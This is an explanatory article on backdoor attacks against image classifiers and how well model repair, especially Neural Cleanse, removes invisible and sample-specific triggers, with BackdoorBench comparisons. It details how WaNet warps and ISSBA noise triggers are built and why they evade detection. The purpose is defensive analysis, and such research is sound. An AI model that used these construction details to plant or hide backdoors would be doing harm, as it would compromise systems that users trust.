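# How well invisible and sample-specific backdoor triggers survive model repair

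## Backdoors, repair and how success is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into the network: it outputs a label the attacker chose whenever the picture contains a certain change, called the trigger. The network performs normally on all other pictures. Model repair means changing a trained network to disable its backdoor while keeping the network useful. The difficulty of repair depends partly on the trigger. Researchers have designed some triggers to be almost invisible, or to take a different form on every image.

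The problem comes from how people obtain their models. Training a large network takes weeks of computation, so many developers pay a cloud service to do it, or download a network that a stranger trained and adapt it to their own task. Either way, they run millions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that they did not produce and cannot interpret.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

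The standard example is the attack in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), demonstrated first on handwritten digits. It uses a patch trigger, a small visible pattern that is the same on every image. For the digits, the patch was either one bright pixel or a small group of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu et al. copied a random share of the training images, added the patch to the copies, and gave them whatever label the attacker wanted. They then retrained an ordinary digit classifier on the original and altered images together, without changing its architecture.

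This works because training treats the doctored copies like any other examples. The weights shift until the network fits them too, and the easy way to fit them is to detect the patch and let it override the digit. The attacker cannot add a second network to look for the patch, so the network the user specified has to learn both tasks. Gu and colleagues found signs of this in the digit classifier, where some first-layer filters had specialised in recognising the trigger.

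They tried all 90 ways of making the network mistake one digit for another. In the worst case, the backdoored network's error rate on clean digits was 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of the triggered digits were not given the attacker's label. A user who checks a delivered model normally measures its accuracy on held-out images, which don't contain the trigger, so the check doesn't reveal the backdoor.

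The better-known demonstration used American traffic signs, with a trigger about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing the trigger as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Gu and colleagues also ran an early test of whether a backdoor outlasts retraining. They retrained the last three layers of the backdoored American network on clean Swedish signs. The resulting network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger, whereas a network built from a clean American model lost just 2.5 points when the trigger appeared. The backdoor therefore partly survived, but this is weak evidence about deliberate repair because the retraining left all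 the earlier layers unchanged and was not meant to remove the backdoor.

If M of N training images carry the trigger, the poisoning ratio is M/N. BadNets changes the labels of those images, which makes it a "dirty-label" attack. In a "clean-label" attack the labels remain correct, so a person looking through the dataset has less to notice.

### What the attacker controls

In *BackdoorBench* (2024), Wu, Chen and colleagues divide attacks by how much the attacker controls. A data-poisoning attacker only supplies images and labels, for instance by publishing a dataset, and the victim trains on them as usual. An attacker who controls training also decides how the network learns, so they can fit the trigger and the weights to each other.

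Gu and colleagues considered the second situation. Their attacker is a dishonest training service that can change the learning settings or even set weights by hand. But their patch attack, BadNets, needs little of that freedom, and Wu and colleagues classify it as data poisoning.

The two main invisible attacks also differ in this way. ISSBA, which hides a message in faint noise, needs only poisoned data, while WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, requires control of the training process. If one survives a repair method better than the other, the cause could therefore be the trigger itself or the way the attacker trained the network.

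### What the defender has

In model repair, the defender receives a trained network without knowing whether it has a backdoor, what the trigger looks like, or which class the attacker chose. The defender has the network's weights and a small set of trustworthy, correctly labelled images.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025 and found that nearly 60% of the defences work after training has finished. They describe access to clean data as a standard assumption, but it is a demanding one for someone who may have downloaded a model because they lacked good data.

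Detection means judging whether a network contains a backdoor, while repair means changing the network to remove it. A defender can attempt repair without detection, for example by routinely retraining every downloaded model on clean images. Some methods combine the two. Neural Cleanse searches for the attacker's trigger and repairs the model only if it finds something suspicious, so a backdoor it misses remains as strong as before.

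### The metrics

Researchers who test a repair method plant the backdoor themselves, so they can measure things that a real defender cannot. Three percentages do most of the work:

- **Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of triggered test images that the network assigns to the attacker's class.
- **Clean accuracy** is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly.
- **Robust accuracy** is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to their true class.

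A good repair lowers ASR, raises robust accuracy, and leaves clean accuracy about the same. ASR and robust accuracy can't add up to more than 100%, because the network gives each triggered image only one label, but they can easily add up to less. If a repaired network has an ASR of 5% and a robust accuracy of 60%, the attacker can no longer control its output reliably, but it still assigns 35% of triggered images to some other wrong class. That repair would be inadequate for a car reading road signs, and ASR alone would not show why.

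To rank methods on one scale, Wu and colleagues also use the defence effectiveness rating (DER), which they took over from earlier work:

DER = (max(0, fall in ASR) − max(0, fall in clean accuracy) + 1) / 2

DER uses the falls in ASR and clean accuracy, expressed as fractions. If a repair lowers ASR from 95% to 15% and clean accuracy from 91% to 89%, the falls are 0.80 and 0.02, so DER is (0.80 − 0.02 + 1) / 2 = 0.89.

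DER runs from 0 to 1, and a defence that does nothing scores 0.5, because neither ASR nor clean accuracy falls. A DER of 0.6 therefore means very little progress. Even a repair that ruins the network can score above 0.5. If clean accuracy in the same network dropped from 91% to 10% (pure guessing among ten classes) while ASR fell from 95% to zero, DER would be 0.57. DER also leaves out robust accuracy, so it does not distinguish a network that recovers the true label from one that swaps the attacker's wrong answer for a different wrong answer. Wu and colleagues added a companion score for this, the robust improvement rate, which has the same form but uses the rise in robust accuracy instead of the fall in ASR. It is safest to read DER alongside the percentages used to calculate it.

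### BackdoorBench

A paper that proposes a defence usually picks its own attacks, networks and settings, so scores often cannot be compared across papers. A group led by Baoyuan Wu at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, built BackdoorBench to make scores comparable. It runs many attacks against many defences in one codebase under one protocol, and it is the source of most like-for-like comparisons between patch triggers and invisible ones.

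Wu, Chen and colleagues presented the first edition of *BackdoorBench* at NeurIPS in 2022. It covers 8 attacks and 9 defences. The attacks include BadNets, WaNet and ISSBA, which the benchmark calls SSBA. Each pairing is run at five poisoning ratios (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%), on five network architectures and four image datasets. Including runs without a defence, there are 8,000 evaluations. Only five of the nine defences start from a trained model and some clean images: plain fine-tuning, fine-pruning, neural attention distillation, Neural Cleanse and adversarial neuron pruning. The other four need the poisoned training set, so they are not model repair in the sense used here.

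The 2024 edition tests 12 attacks against 16 defences, again at five ratios and on four datasets, but with four architectures. One is a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of small tiles. The edition contains 11,492 of the 15,360 evaluations in the full grid. Some of the missing combinations are impossible. For example, a clean-label attack that poisons only images of the target class runs out of such images at high ratios. The codebase has grown to 20 attacks and 32 defences, more than the published tests cover. In August 2025 the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published a longer version of *BackdoorBench* by Wu, Chen and colleagues, with more tools for analysis and the same 11,492 evaluations.

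In the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* for the first edition, Wu, Chen and colleagues explain three design choices that affect how far one can trust the benchmark's numbers.

Wu and colleagues fixed the hyper-parameters, the settings a person chooses before running a method, such as how many neurons to prune or how strongly to weigh one goal against another. The benchmark uses the values recommended by a method's inventors where they exist. Otherwise, Wu and colleagues looked for values that roughly reproduced the published results and kept them for all other experiments. They did not tune each method separately because the search would have taken far too much computing time, and because the tuned scores would have been misleading, since in practice there is no rule for finding the best setting. The second reason seems right to me, because a defender without the trigger cannot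 measure the attack success rate (ASR) and so cannot tune against it. However, with fixed values, a poor score may reflect a poor setting for that dataset or network, and pruning methods are especially sensitive to their settings.

They also ran each evaluation with a single random seed. Fixing the seed makes the random parts of training, such as the starting weights, reproducible, but a single run doesn't show how much results vary between seeds. Wu and colleagues measured this variation by repeating their experiments on poisoning ratios with five seeds. Results varied little for most defences but widely for Neural Cleanse, whose detection step found the backdoor in some runs and missed it in others, and for anti-backdoor learning, which needs the poisoned training set. A single Neural Cleanse score therefore deserves much less weight than a single fine-tuning score.

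The defences that fine-tune a model get clean images equal in number to 5% of the training set, all from the same source as the original data. For a training set of 50,000, that is 2,500 images. A defender with a few dozen images, or with pictures from a different camera, would be worse off, and the main benchmark results do not cover either case.

Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a much harder collection with a thousand classes. Most evaluations used simple visible patches, and very few included an attacker who knew about the defence and adapted to it. BackdoorBench does much to correct the neglect of invisible triggers. It does less about the other problems, since its images are no larger than 64 by 64 pixels and its attacks mostly stay the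 same whatever the defence.

### The reference setting

Scores are comparable only when the dataset, network and poisoning ratio match. The reference setting is BackdoorBench's test on CIFAR-10 with a PreAct-ResNet18 network and a 10% poisoning ratio. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. PreAct-ResNet18 is a fairly small convolutional network, a type that processes an image by combining local patterns.

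At a 10% poisoning ratio, the highest of the benchmark's five, 5,000 of the training images carry the trigger. That is a lot for an attacker to add to someone else's dataset unnoticed. The target is always class 0, airplanes. The BadNets trigger is a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of the 1,024-pixel image.

When trained on clean data, the same network reaches 93.90% clean accuracy in the 2022 edition and 93.65% in the 2024 edition. A network that misclassifies about 6% of images, with its errors spread over the nine other classes, will label somewhat under 1% of non-airplanes as airplanes even without a backdoor. An ASR of around 1% in the reference setting is therefore about as low as a complete repair can be expected to reach, and is no sign that a backdoor remains.

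## How warping and steganographic triggers are made

A patch trigger adds something foreign to the picture. Of the two main invisible attacks, WaNet shifts pixels already in the picture, while ISSBA adds faint noise tailored to it. The difference matters for repair because a trigger's construction determines what the network must learn in order to respond to it.

### WaNet: one warp for every image

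People easily notice a part of an image that clashes with the rest, but they are bad at noticing small geometric distortions, which neural networks detect well. Nguyen and Tran (2021) therefore used an elastic warp as the trigger in *WaNet*, stretching some areas of the image and squeezing others. They rejected rotations and changes of perspective because these also occur when someone photographs the same scene from another angle.

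The attacker creates a single warp and uses it on every image:

1. Lay an evenly spaced grid of k by k control points over the image, and give each point a random horizontal and a random vertical shift between −1 and 1.
2. Divide all the shifts by their average absolute size, so that the average becomes 1, and multiply them by a strength s.
3. Enlarge the coarse grid to the size of the image by bicubic interpolation, which fits smooth curves through the known values. Every pixel now has its own shift, similar to that of its neighbours.
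4. Clip any shift that would point outside the image, since this would leave a suspicious black border.
5. For each pixel of the new image, follow its shift to a point in the original and take the colour found there.

With R for the random numbers of step 1 and M for the finished field of shifts, the first four steps are:

M = clip(enlarge(normalise(R) × s))

Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5, so the whole trigger comes from 32 random numbers (two shifts for each of 16 control points). The points move by half a pixel on average in each direction. Nguyen and Tran judged the effect almost invisible when k was below 6 and s was below 0.75.

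Step 5 slightly blends neighbouring pixels as well as moving them. The shift usually leads to a point between pixels, where the original has no colour value, so the program takes a weighted average of the surrounding pixels. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the values 100 and 140. If the shift leads to a point halfway between them, the new pixel gets 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 140 = 120. If the point is a quarter of the way from the first pixel to the second, it gets 110. Pixel values don't change where the neighbours are equal, but they can change a lot at a sharp edge, so the same warp alters the values of every image differently.

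### The noise mode

An attacker could train a network on clean images with their true labels and warped images with the target label, as in BadNets. Nguyen and Tran tried this, and the network performed well on both, but it had learned to respond to pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. They discovered this because Neural Cleanse, which searches for triggers, found a few scattered dots that made the network assign images to the target class. They do not say exactly what the traces were, though the blending of neighbouring pixels is a plausible source.

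Their remedy was a third kind of training example, which they called the noise mode. These images get the attacker's warp with random shifts added pixel by pixel, but keep their true label. In their experiments, 10% of the images got the attacker's warp and the target label, 20% got a randomly altered warp and the true label, and 70% stayed unchanged. Images with altered warps also contain traces of interpolation, so those traces no longer predict the target label and the network has to recognise the attacker's particular warp.

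On CIFAR-10, the resulting network correctly classified 94.15% of clean images and 93.55% of images distorted with a different warp, and it gave 99.55% of triggered images the target label. Across eight networks, each with a newly generated warp, the ASR averaged 99.40% with a standard deviation of 0.21 points, so the attack did not depend on one particular random warp.

The noise mode was meant to make the backdoor harder to find. It did not make the attack stronger, since accuracy and ASR were similar without it. The noise mode explicitly trains a WaNet network on what should *not* activate the backdoor, which an ISSBA network is not taught. In principle an attacker could put the altered images into a public dataset, because the noise mode changes only images and labels, but at these settings that would mean tampering with 30% of the dataset.

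The warp can also be too faint to work. When Nguyen and Tran reduced k or s too far, the ASR fell. The network can't easily distinguish barely warped images from clean images with wrong labels, and because they are a small minority, it tends not to learn from them.

### What people notice

Nguyen and Tran also tested whether people could see the warp. They took 25 photographs of German traffic signs, made a triggered copy of each, and asked 40 people which of the 50 images were genuine. This gave 2,000 answers for each type of trigger. The participants had first learned how the attack worked and what to look for.

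When participants judged whether images were genuine, 28.0% of their answers were wrong for WaNet, compared with at most 7.7% for the four earlier triggers (a patch, a blended picture, a pattern of stripes and a fake reflection). Guessing would give 50%, so the warp was much harder to see than the earlier triggers but not invisible. Participants mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones. Two of the images they caught most often showed a round sign that was not quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. Traffic signs may be a hard case for a warp because people know what shape they should be. Participants had also been briefed, which an ordinary reviewer would not have been.

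Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, repeated the test with 40 people and the same settings, and 30.9% of the answers about WaNet were wrong. Their own trigger reduces the image's colour depth from 8 bits per channel to 5 and spreads the rounding errors over nearby pixels to hide the banding. For that trigger, 49.4% of answers were wrong, about what guessing would produce. Each team found its own trigger the hardest to see, but the two results for WaNet are close, and a rival team had no reason to exaggerate how hard WaNet is to see. Neither test included ISSBA.

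These tests are relevant to someone who inspects training data or monitors the images that reach a deployed model. They provide little evidence about model repair, where the defender never sees a triggered image. If an invisible backdoor survives repair better than a patch-based one, the reason must be how the network learned the trigger, not that people can't see it.

### ISSBA: a message hidden in noise

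Steganography means hiding a message inside something ordinary-looking. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, adapted StegaStamp, a neural network that other researchers had designed to hide links in photographs. Its encoder and decoder learn together on clean images. The encoder takes an image and a short string of text and produces a new image that should look the same. The decoder has to recover the string from the new image alone.

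Training balances four penalties. Three grow with the difference between the old and new images: one measures raw pixel changes, one uses a neural network's estimate of how different the images would look to a person, and one comes from a critic network. The fourth grows with the decoder's mistakes in reading the string. The encoder must change the image enough for the decoder to read the string, but larger changes increase the other three penalties, so it learns to add faint noise over the whole image. It adapts the noise to each image, so the pattern differs from one image to the next.

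The attack itself is simple once the encoder exists:

1. The attacker picks a string, such as the name of the target class.
2. The attacker runs a share of the training images through the encoder with that string and gives them the target label.
3. The victim trains a classifier on the poisoned dataset in the ordinary way.
4. To activate the backdoor, the attacker runs a new image through the same encoder.

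The victim never handles the encoder or the decoder. The classifier learns its own link between the encoder's noise and the target label. The decoder is needed only during preparation, to make the encoder leave a signal that a network can detect. Li and colleagues took 7 hours and 35 minutes to train the pair for the larger of their two datasets, after which the encoder took about 0.2 seconds per image.

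That dataset was a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and 100,000 training images of 224 by 224 pixels. At a 10% poisoning ratio, the attack reached an ASR of 99.5%, with clean accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 85.8% for a network without a backdoor. On a set of photographs of 100 celebrities, the ASR was 100%. BadNets, which used a white square as its trigger, did about equally well on both datasets, so the network could learn a trigger that looks far more complicated about as well as it learned the square.

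An attacker can train the encoder on data other than the victim's. When Li and colleagues trained it on the face images and used it to attack the ImageNet classifier, the attack success rate was 99.4%. An attacker can therefore reuse one encoder for many datasets, provided the images are the same size.

### How faint the noise really is

By the usual measures of image quality, ISSBA is less invisible than its name suggests. Li and colleagues calculated the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic score based on the average squared change per pixel, with higher scores for images closer to the original. On ImageNet, ISSBA scored 27.2 and the blended trigger 45.8, which means ISSBA made about 70 times as much squared change. ISSBA's score was only slightly higher than the BadNets patch's 25.6. The largest change to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, was 83 for ISSBA and 23 for the blended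 trigger.

However, the blended trigger in that comparison was a 20-by-20-pixel square laid over the corner at 10% opacity. It left more than 99% of the image untouched, so the average change had to be tiny. Li and colleagues point out that the square was still quite obvious, especially on a dark background, and that their own images looked natural, but they did not test this on people.

Gao, Li and colleagues measured four of the triggers with the same metrics in *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023). The table shows their results for CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels. LPIPS uses a neural network to estimate visible difference (lower means more similar), and SSIM compares local structure (1 means identical).

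| Trigger | Pixels changed | Largest change (0 to 1) | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 9 | 0.81 | below 0.001 | 0.974 |
| Blended | 1,020 | 0.19 | 0.028 | 0.774 |
| WaNet | 1,016 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 0.973 |
| ISSBA | 1,024 | 0.05 | below 0.001 | 0.989 |

Here ISSBA comes out well ahead of the blended trigger, the reverse of the earlier result. The main reason is that Gao and colleagues blended a cartoon cat across the whole image at a strength of 0.2. Their ISSBA noise was also much fainter, with changes of at most 5% of the scale instead of about a third. At the 1% poisoning ratio they used, it failed to plant a working backdoor on CIFAR-10. The visibility of both ISSBA and blended triggers depends on the settings.

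The scores also poorly predict what people notice. A patch and a warp have almost the same SSIM, but people in the traffic-sign tests spotted patches far more often.

### Two properties that are easy to confuse

Papers often describe ISSBA as both invisible and sample-specific, which are separate properties. A trigger is invisible if people have trouble seeing it, which protects the attacker from anyone who inspects the images. It is sample-specific if its pixel pattern differs from image to image, which is supposed to protect against defences that look for one pattern shared by all triggered images.

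In the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues classify attacks on both counts:

| Trigger | Visibility | Pattern across images | What the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | visible | same | data |
| Blended | invisible | same | data |
| LF | invisible | same | data |
| Input-aware | visible | varies | training |
| ISSBA | invisible | varies | data |
| WaNet | invisible | varies | training |

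The Blended attack mixes a fixed picture into every image. BackdoorBench uses a cartoon cat at a strength of 0.2, so each new pixel is 80% of the original value plus 20% of the cat's. An image pixel of 100 blended with a cat pixel of 250 becomes 130. The
trigger is hard to call invisible, since people took only 1.4% and 2.3% of blended images for genuine ones in the two traffic-sign tests.

*Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (Zeng, Park and colleagues, 2021) introduced the low-frequency trigger (LF) after analysing existing triggers. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from slow changes in brightness (low frequencies) to abrupt changes between adjacent pixels (high frequencies). Low frequencies dominate in natural photographs because colours mostly change gradually. The paper found that the triggers of the time all added unusually strong high frequencies. A small patch adds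 them through its sharp edges, and blending adds them because it combines two unrelated pictures, which makes neighbouring pixels match less well than usual.

These traces made the triggers detectable. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on clean images and on images they had altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends. It detected 98.5% of triggered images on average, although it was not trained on the actual triggers. On CIFAR-10 it detected 90.5% of BadNets images, compared with 1.4% for a detector that used ordinary pixels.

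They then looked for a trigger without high frequencies. Smoothing an existing trigger made it too weak, so they used optimisation to search for a smooth pattern that still worked. Wu and colleagues write that the BackdoorBench version starts from a universal adversarial perturbation (one pattern of slight changes that makes a normal network misclassify most images) and filters out the high frequencies. The resulting trigger is hard to see, but it is the same for every image.

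Input-aware triggers differ from image to image but can be visible. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), Nguyen and Tran, who published WaNet a year later, trained a generator network together with the classifier. The generator produces a pattern for each image, which replaces some of the pixels. Its training penalizes similar patterns on different images, because otherwise it would produce the same pattern for all of them. But nothing keeps the pattern faint. Wu and colleagues found that triggered images were clearly different from the originals on the Tiny ImageNet dataset, and they warn that the method can seriously damage an image's content.

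### How specific the triggers are

Li and colleagues define an attack as sample-specific if any two different images receive different triggers. This requirement is weak because two noise patterns that differ in a single pixel would satisfy it, even if either one activated the backdoor on every image.

Nguyen and Tran's 2020 paper sets a much stricter standard for what it calls a strictly input-aware attack. The triggers for two images must differ by at least a fixed proportion of the difference between the images, and a trigger made for one image must not work on another. Nguyen and Tran enforced the second condition by training on some images that carried another image's trigger but kept their true label, much as WaNet's noise mode later did. Triggers made for other images did little harm on CIFAR-10, where the network correctly classified 88.16% of the images carrying them, compared with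 94.65% of clean images. Wang and colleagues adopted the second condition in their definition of an input-dependent trigger.

WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but the resulting change in pixel values varies because it depends on which pixels the warp moves and blends. WaNet therefore fits the weak definition only if "trigger" means the change in pixel values. Wu and colleagues list WaNet as sample-specific, yet they describe it as a fixed warping function in the supplement to the first edition. Both descriptions are correct, but the second is more useful to a defender because it shows that there is one rule to find, provided the search covers warps as well as pixel patterns.

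Li and colleagues tested whether an ISSBA trigger works on an image it wasn't made for. They added the noise that the encoder had made for one image to another image and gave the result to the backdoored network. The ASR fell from 99.5% to 23.3% on ImageNet, but only from 100% to 98.1% on the faces.

So on faces the noise hardly needs to match the image. Li and colleagues suggest that the learned trigger generalises because facial features are so alike. They had also aligned and cropped all the faces, which probably made the noise patterns more alike too. Noise taken from a single face would usually work on the others, which gives the defender the kind of shared pattern that a sample-specific attack is meant to avoid. The 23.3% on ImageNet is also far above the rate for a network without a backdoor, which gave almost none of the test images the target label. Li and colleagues did not run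 the experiment on CIFAR-10, so it is unclear where the reference setting falls between the face and ImageNet results.

Wu and colleagues found that a network with an ISSBA backdoor is also likely to respond to many other hidden strings of the same length, although they give no percentage. When Li and colleagues ran unrelated pictures and images of pure random noise through the encoder, the ASR was at least 99.9%. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise that the encoder has processed an image, whatever message it wrote. This cannot fully explain the results, because if the encoder left the same mark on every image, the noise it adds to one ImageNet picture would work much more often than it does when moved to another. The network seems to rely partly on how the noise fits the image beneath it.

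Attacks other than ISSBA also produce loose triggers. Wu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch in one corner and then moved the patch. A network trained with the patch in the top left also responded to one in the top right, but not to one in either bottom corner. With Blended, a network trained on a faint picture also responded to a stronger version, but one trained on a strong picture often did not respond to a faint version. A defender searching for a trigger therefore only needs to find a pattern close enough to the attacker's for the network to treat it the same way.

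## Repair by reconstructing the trigger

A defender who had the trigger could repair the network by adding the trigger to clean images, keeping their true labels, and training the network on them until it ignored the trigger. Trigger reconstruction tries to recover something close enough to the trigger from the network itself. The standard method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. The WaNet and ISSBA papers both report tests in which Neural Cleanse failed against their attacks, but BackdoorBench's results are more mixed.

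### How Neural Cleanse works

A normal network labels a photograph of a truck "airplane" only after a large change to the image. In a network with a BadNets backdoor, a few white pixels are enough, and the same pixels work on photographs of ships and cats. Neural Cleanse searches each class for a small change that makes the network assign other images to that class, and treats an unusually small one as evidence of a backdoor.

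The search describes a trigger with a pattern p, which is a picture the size of the input, and a mask m, which gives each pixel a number from 0 to 1. That number sets how much of the pattern replaces the original. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, write the BadNets trigger in the same form:

triggered image = x · (1 − m) + p · m

For the patch in the reference setting, m is 1 at nine pixels and 0 everywhere else. For each class k, Neural Cleanse looks for the m and p that minimise

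average loss(f(x · (1 − m) + p · m), k) + λ · (sum of m)

Here f is the network, and the loss is low when the network assigns the altered image to class k. The average is over the defender's clean images, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes large masks. The search works like training, but it changes the mask and pattern while the weights stay fixed. BackdoorBench runs one search per class, each with up to 80 passes through the clean images, so a thousand-class network needs a hundred times as many searches as a ten-class one.

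Neural Cleanse then compares the mask sums of all the classes. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its sum from the median sum, divided by a typical distance (the median of all those distances, multiplied by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation). Neural Cleanse treats a class as the attacker's target if its sum is below the median and its index exceeds 2. Suppose the median sum is 60 and the typical distance is 15. A class with a sum of 12 has an index of (60 − 12) / 15 = 3.2, so Neural Cleanse repairs the network. If the smallest sum were 35, its index would be only 1.7 and the network would be left unchanged.

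The repair step trains the network on clean images, with the reconstructed trigger added to some of them and their true labels kept. Wu and colleagues describe this step as pruning, but their settings include an "unlearning ratio" of 0.2, which fits retraining with the trigger on a fifth of the images.

### The assumptions that warps and noise break

A warp can't be written as a mask and a pattern. If a pixel has the value 100 and its neighbour has the value 140, a warp that moves the sampling point halfway between them changes the first pixel to 120. In another image, where the same two pixels are 30 and 20, the warp changes the first pixel to 25. One mask value and one pattern value would have to turn 100 into 120 and 30 into 25. This requires a mask value of about −0.36, which is impossible because blending can only pull both values towards the pattern value.

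ISSBA breaks a different assumption, that all triggered images share a trigger. Li and colleagues point out that Neural Cleanse's result is valid only under this assumption, because it looks for one pattern that converts any image to the target class. ISSBA's encoder adds different noise to each image, so the search has no single correct pattern to find.

Neural Cleanse also assumes that the backdoor's mask will be abnormally small compared with the masks of the other classes, and this assumption matters even when the pattern is constant. The BadNets patch in the reference setting has a mask sum of 9, while BackdoorBench's Blended trigger, with a strength of 0.2 over all 1,024 pixels, has a mask sum of about 205. The Blended trigger fits the formula perfectly and is the same on every image, but its mask may not be abnormally small. ISSBA also covers the whole image. On the face dataset, noise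 made for one image worked on nearly all the others, so an almost universal pattern existed there. If Neural Cleanse misses such a backdoor, the noise's spread across the image is a better explanation than its variation between images.

None of this makes detection impossible, because any small pattern that the network treats like the trigger is enough.

### What the inventors reported

Nguyen and Tran ran Neural Cleanse on networks backdoored with WaNet for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and celebrity faces. All four had an anomaly index below 2, so Neural Cleanse did not flag them. On the digits and CIFAR-10, the index was lower than for a clean network.

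The reconstructed patterns help explain why Neural Cleanse missed WaNet. For a clean CIFAR-10 network, the best pattern it found for "airplane" looked roughly like an airplane and was large enough to overwrite the picture. It found a similar pattern for a WaNet network trained with the noise mode, which teaches the network to ignore other warps. Without the noise mode, Neural Cleanse found only scattered dots and flagged the network as backdoored.

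WaNet also evaded Neural Cleanse in an "all-to-all" version, where the trigger makes the model assign each image to the class after its true one in the list. Evasion is easier in this version because Neural Cleanse searches for one class that stands out, and here every class is a target.

Li and colleagues tested ISSBA on an ImageNet subset and a face dataset. For BadNets and Blended, Neural Cleanse reconstructed something like the real trigger, a white square in the bottom right corner. For ISSBA it produced a meaningless pattern, and the anomaly index was lower than for the other two attacks. The success against Blended is consistent with the argument about size, because their version used a faint 20-by-20-pixel square with a mask sum of 40 in an image of more than 50,000 pixels.

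### What the benchmark found

The first edition of BackdoorBench reports very different results. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on CIFAR-10 before and after Neural Cleanse. VGG-19 is an older convolutional network with 19 layers of weights.

| Trigger | PreAct-ResNet18, 10% poisoned | VGG-19, 10% | PreAct-ResNet18, 5% | VGG-19, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0 → 1.3 | 95.9 → 1.0 | 88.7 → 1.2 | 94.4 → 1.0 |
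| Blended | 99.9 → 99.9 | 99.1 → 1.8 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 98.0 → 2.6 |
| LF | 99.3 → 1.4 | 93.9 → 10.0 | 98.0 → 98.0 | 86.0 → 8.6 |
| ISSBA | 97.9 → 0.6 | 91.9 → 91.9 | 94.9 → 0.8 | 81.2 → 2.3 |
| Input-aware | 98.3 → 0.8 | 94.6 → 94.6 | 90.2 → 90.2 | 71.7 → 2.9 |
| WaNet | 89.7 → 7.5 | 88.9 → 88.9 | 85.5 → 85.5 | 4.0 → 4.0 |

In the reference setting, Neural Cleanse removed ISSBA and WaNet, the two main invisible backdoors, but missed Blended, an older and cruder trigger. The repaired networks also classified most triggered inputs correctly, with robust accuracy of 87.0% for ISSBA and 85.1% for WaNet, close to the 89.2% for BadNets. Clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points for ISSBA and rose by 0.6 points for WaNet.

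The pattern nearly reversed on VGG-19 at the same poisoning ratio. Neural Cleanse removed the BadNets and Blended backdoors but left the ISSBA, Input-aware and WaNet backdoors intact.

In the table, Neural Cleanse either lowered the ASR to 10% or less or left it unchanged. Where the ASR was unchanged, clean accuracy also stayed the same to within 0.02 points. Retraining would have changed clean accuracy by more than that, so the detection step must have found nothing in these networks and the repair never started. The ASR for ISSBA on VGG-19 is 91.9% because no class crossed the detection threshold, not because the backdoor resisted repair.

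This all-or-nothing behaviour is also why the scores for Neural Cleanse varied so widely when Wu and colleagues repeated their runs with five random seeds. They report the mean and standard deviation, but a mean ASR of 40% could come from three successful repairs and two networks with a fully working backdoor, with no single network near 40%. It would be more useful to report the share of runs in which Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor.

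The results at 5% poisoning also seem to reflect chance. On PreAct-ResNet18, repair removed the LF, Input-aware and WaNet backdoors at 10% poisoning but left them untouched at 5%. On VGG-19, the ISSBA and Input-aware backdoors were untouched at 10% and removed at 5%. If the ratio itself had caused these changes, it would probably have shifted both networks in the same direction. Each of these scores comes from a single seed.

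At 10% poisoning, Neural Cleanse removed both ISSBA (84.1% to 8.5%) and WaNet (73.8% to 1.9%) from DenseNet-161. On MobileNetV3-Large at the same rate, it removed ISSBA (85.1% to 4.0%) but left WaNet at 70.9%. Counting these results with the table, and leaving out the VGG-19 network in which WaNet never worked, Neural Cleanse removed BadNets in six of six cases, ISSBA in five of six and WaNet in two of five. There are few cases, but they suggest that Neural Cleanse reliably removes only the BadNets patch, and that WaNet's warp survives more often than ISSBA's noise.

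On a vision transformer, Neural Cleanse lowered the attack success rate of ISSBA from 97.6% to 8.2%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 46.2%. Plain fine-tuning with the benchmark's settings reduced clean accuracy about as much, so the loss probably came from the retraining rather than the reconstructed trigger.

### Reconciling the two sets of results

The WaNet results conflict directly, since Nguyen and Tran used the same dataset and type of network as the reference setting, and Wu and colleagues also trained WaNet to respond only to the attacker's warp. One possible explanation is that the benchmark's WaNet is weaker, with an ASR of 89.7% before repair compared with 99.55% in the original paper. It may have learned the warp less cleanly and kept some of the pixel-level cues that the noise mode is meant to remove. The conflict could also be due to chance, given how much the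 detection step varies.

For ISSBA the two tests differ more. Li and colleagues used images of 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images have. They found that the noise depended strongly on the image for ImageNet but hardly at all for faces. If the noise on CIFAR-10 behaves more like the noise on faces, one pattern could activate the backdoor on most images, and Neural Cleanse could find that pattern.

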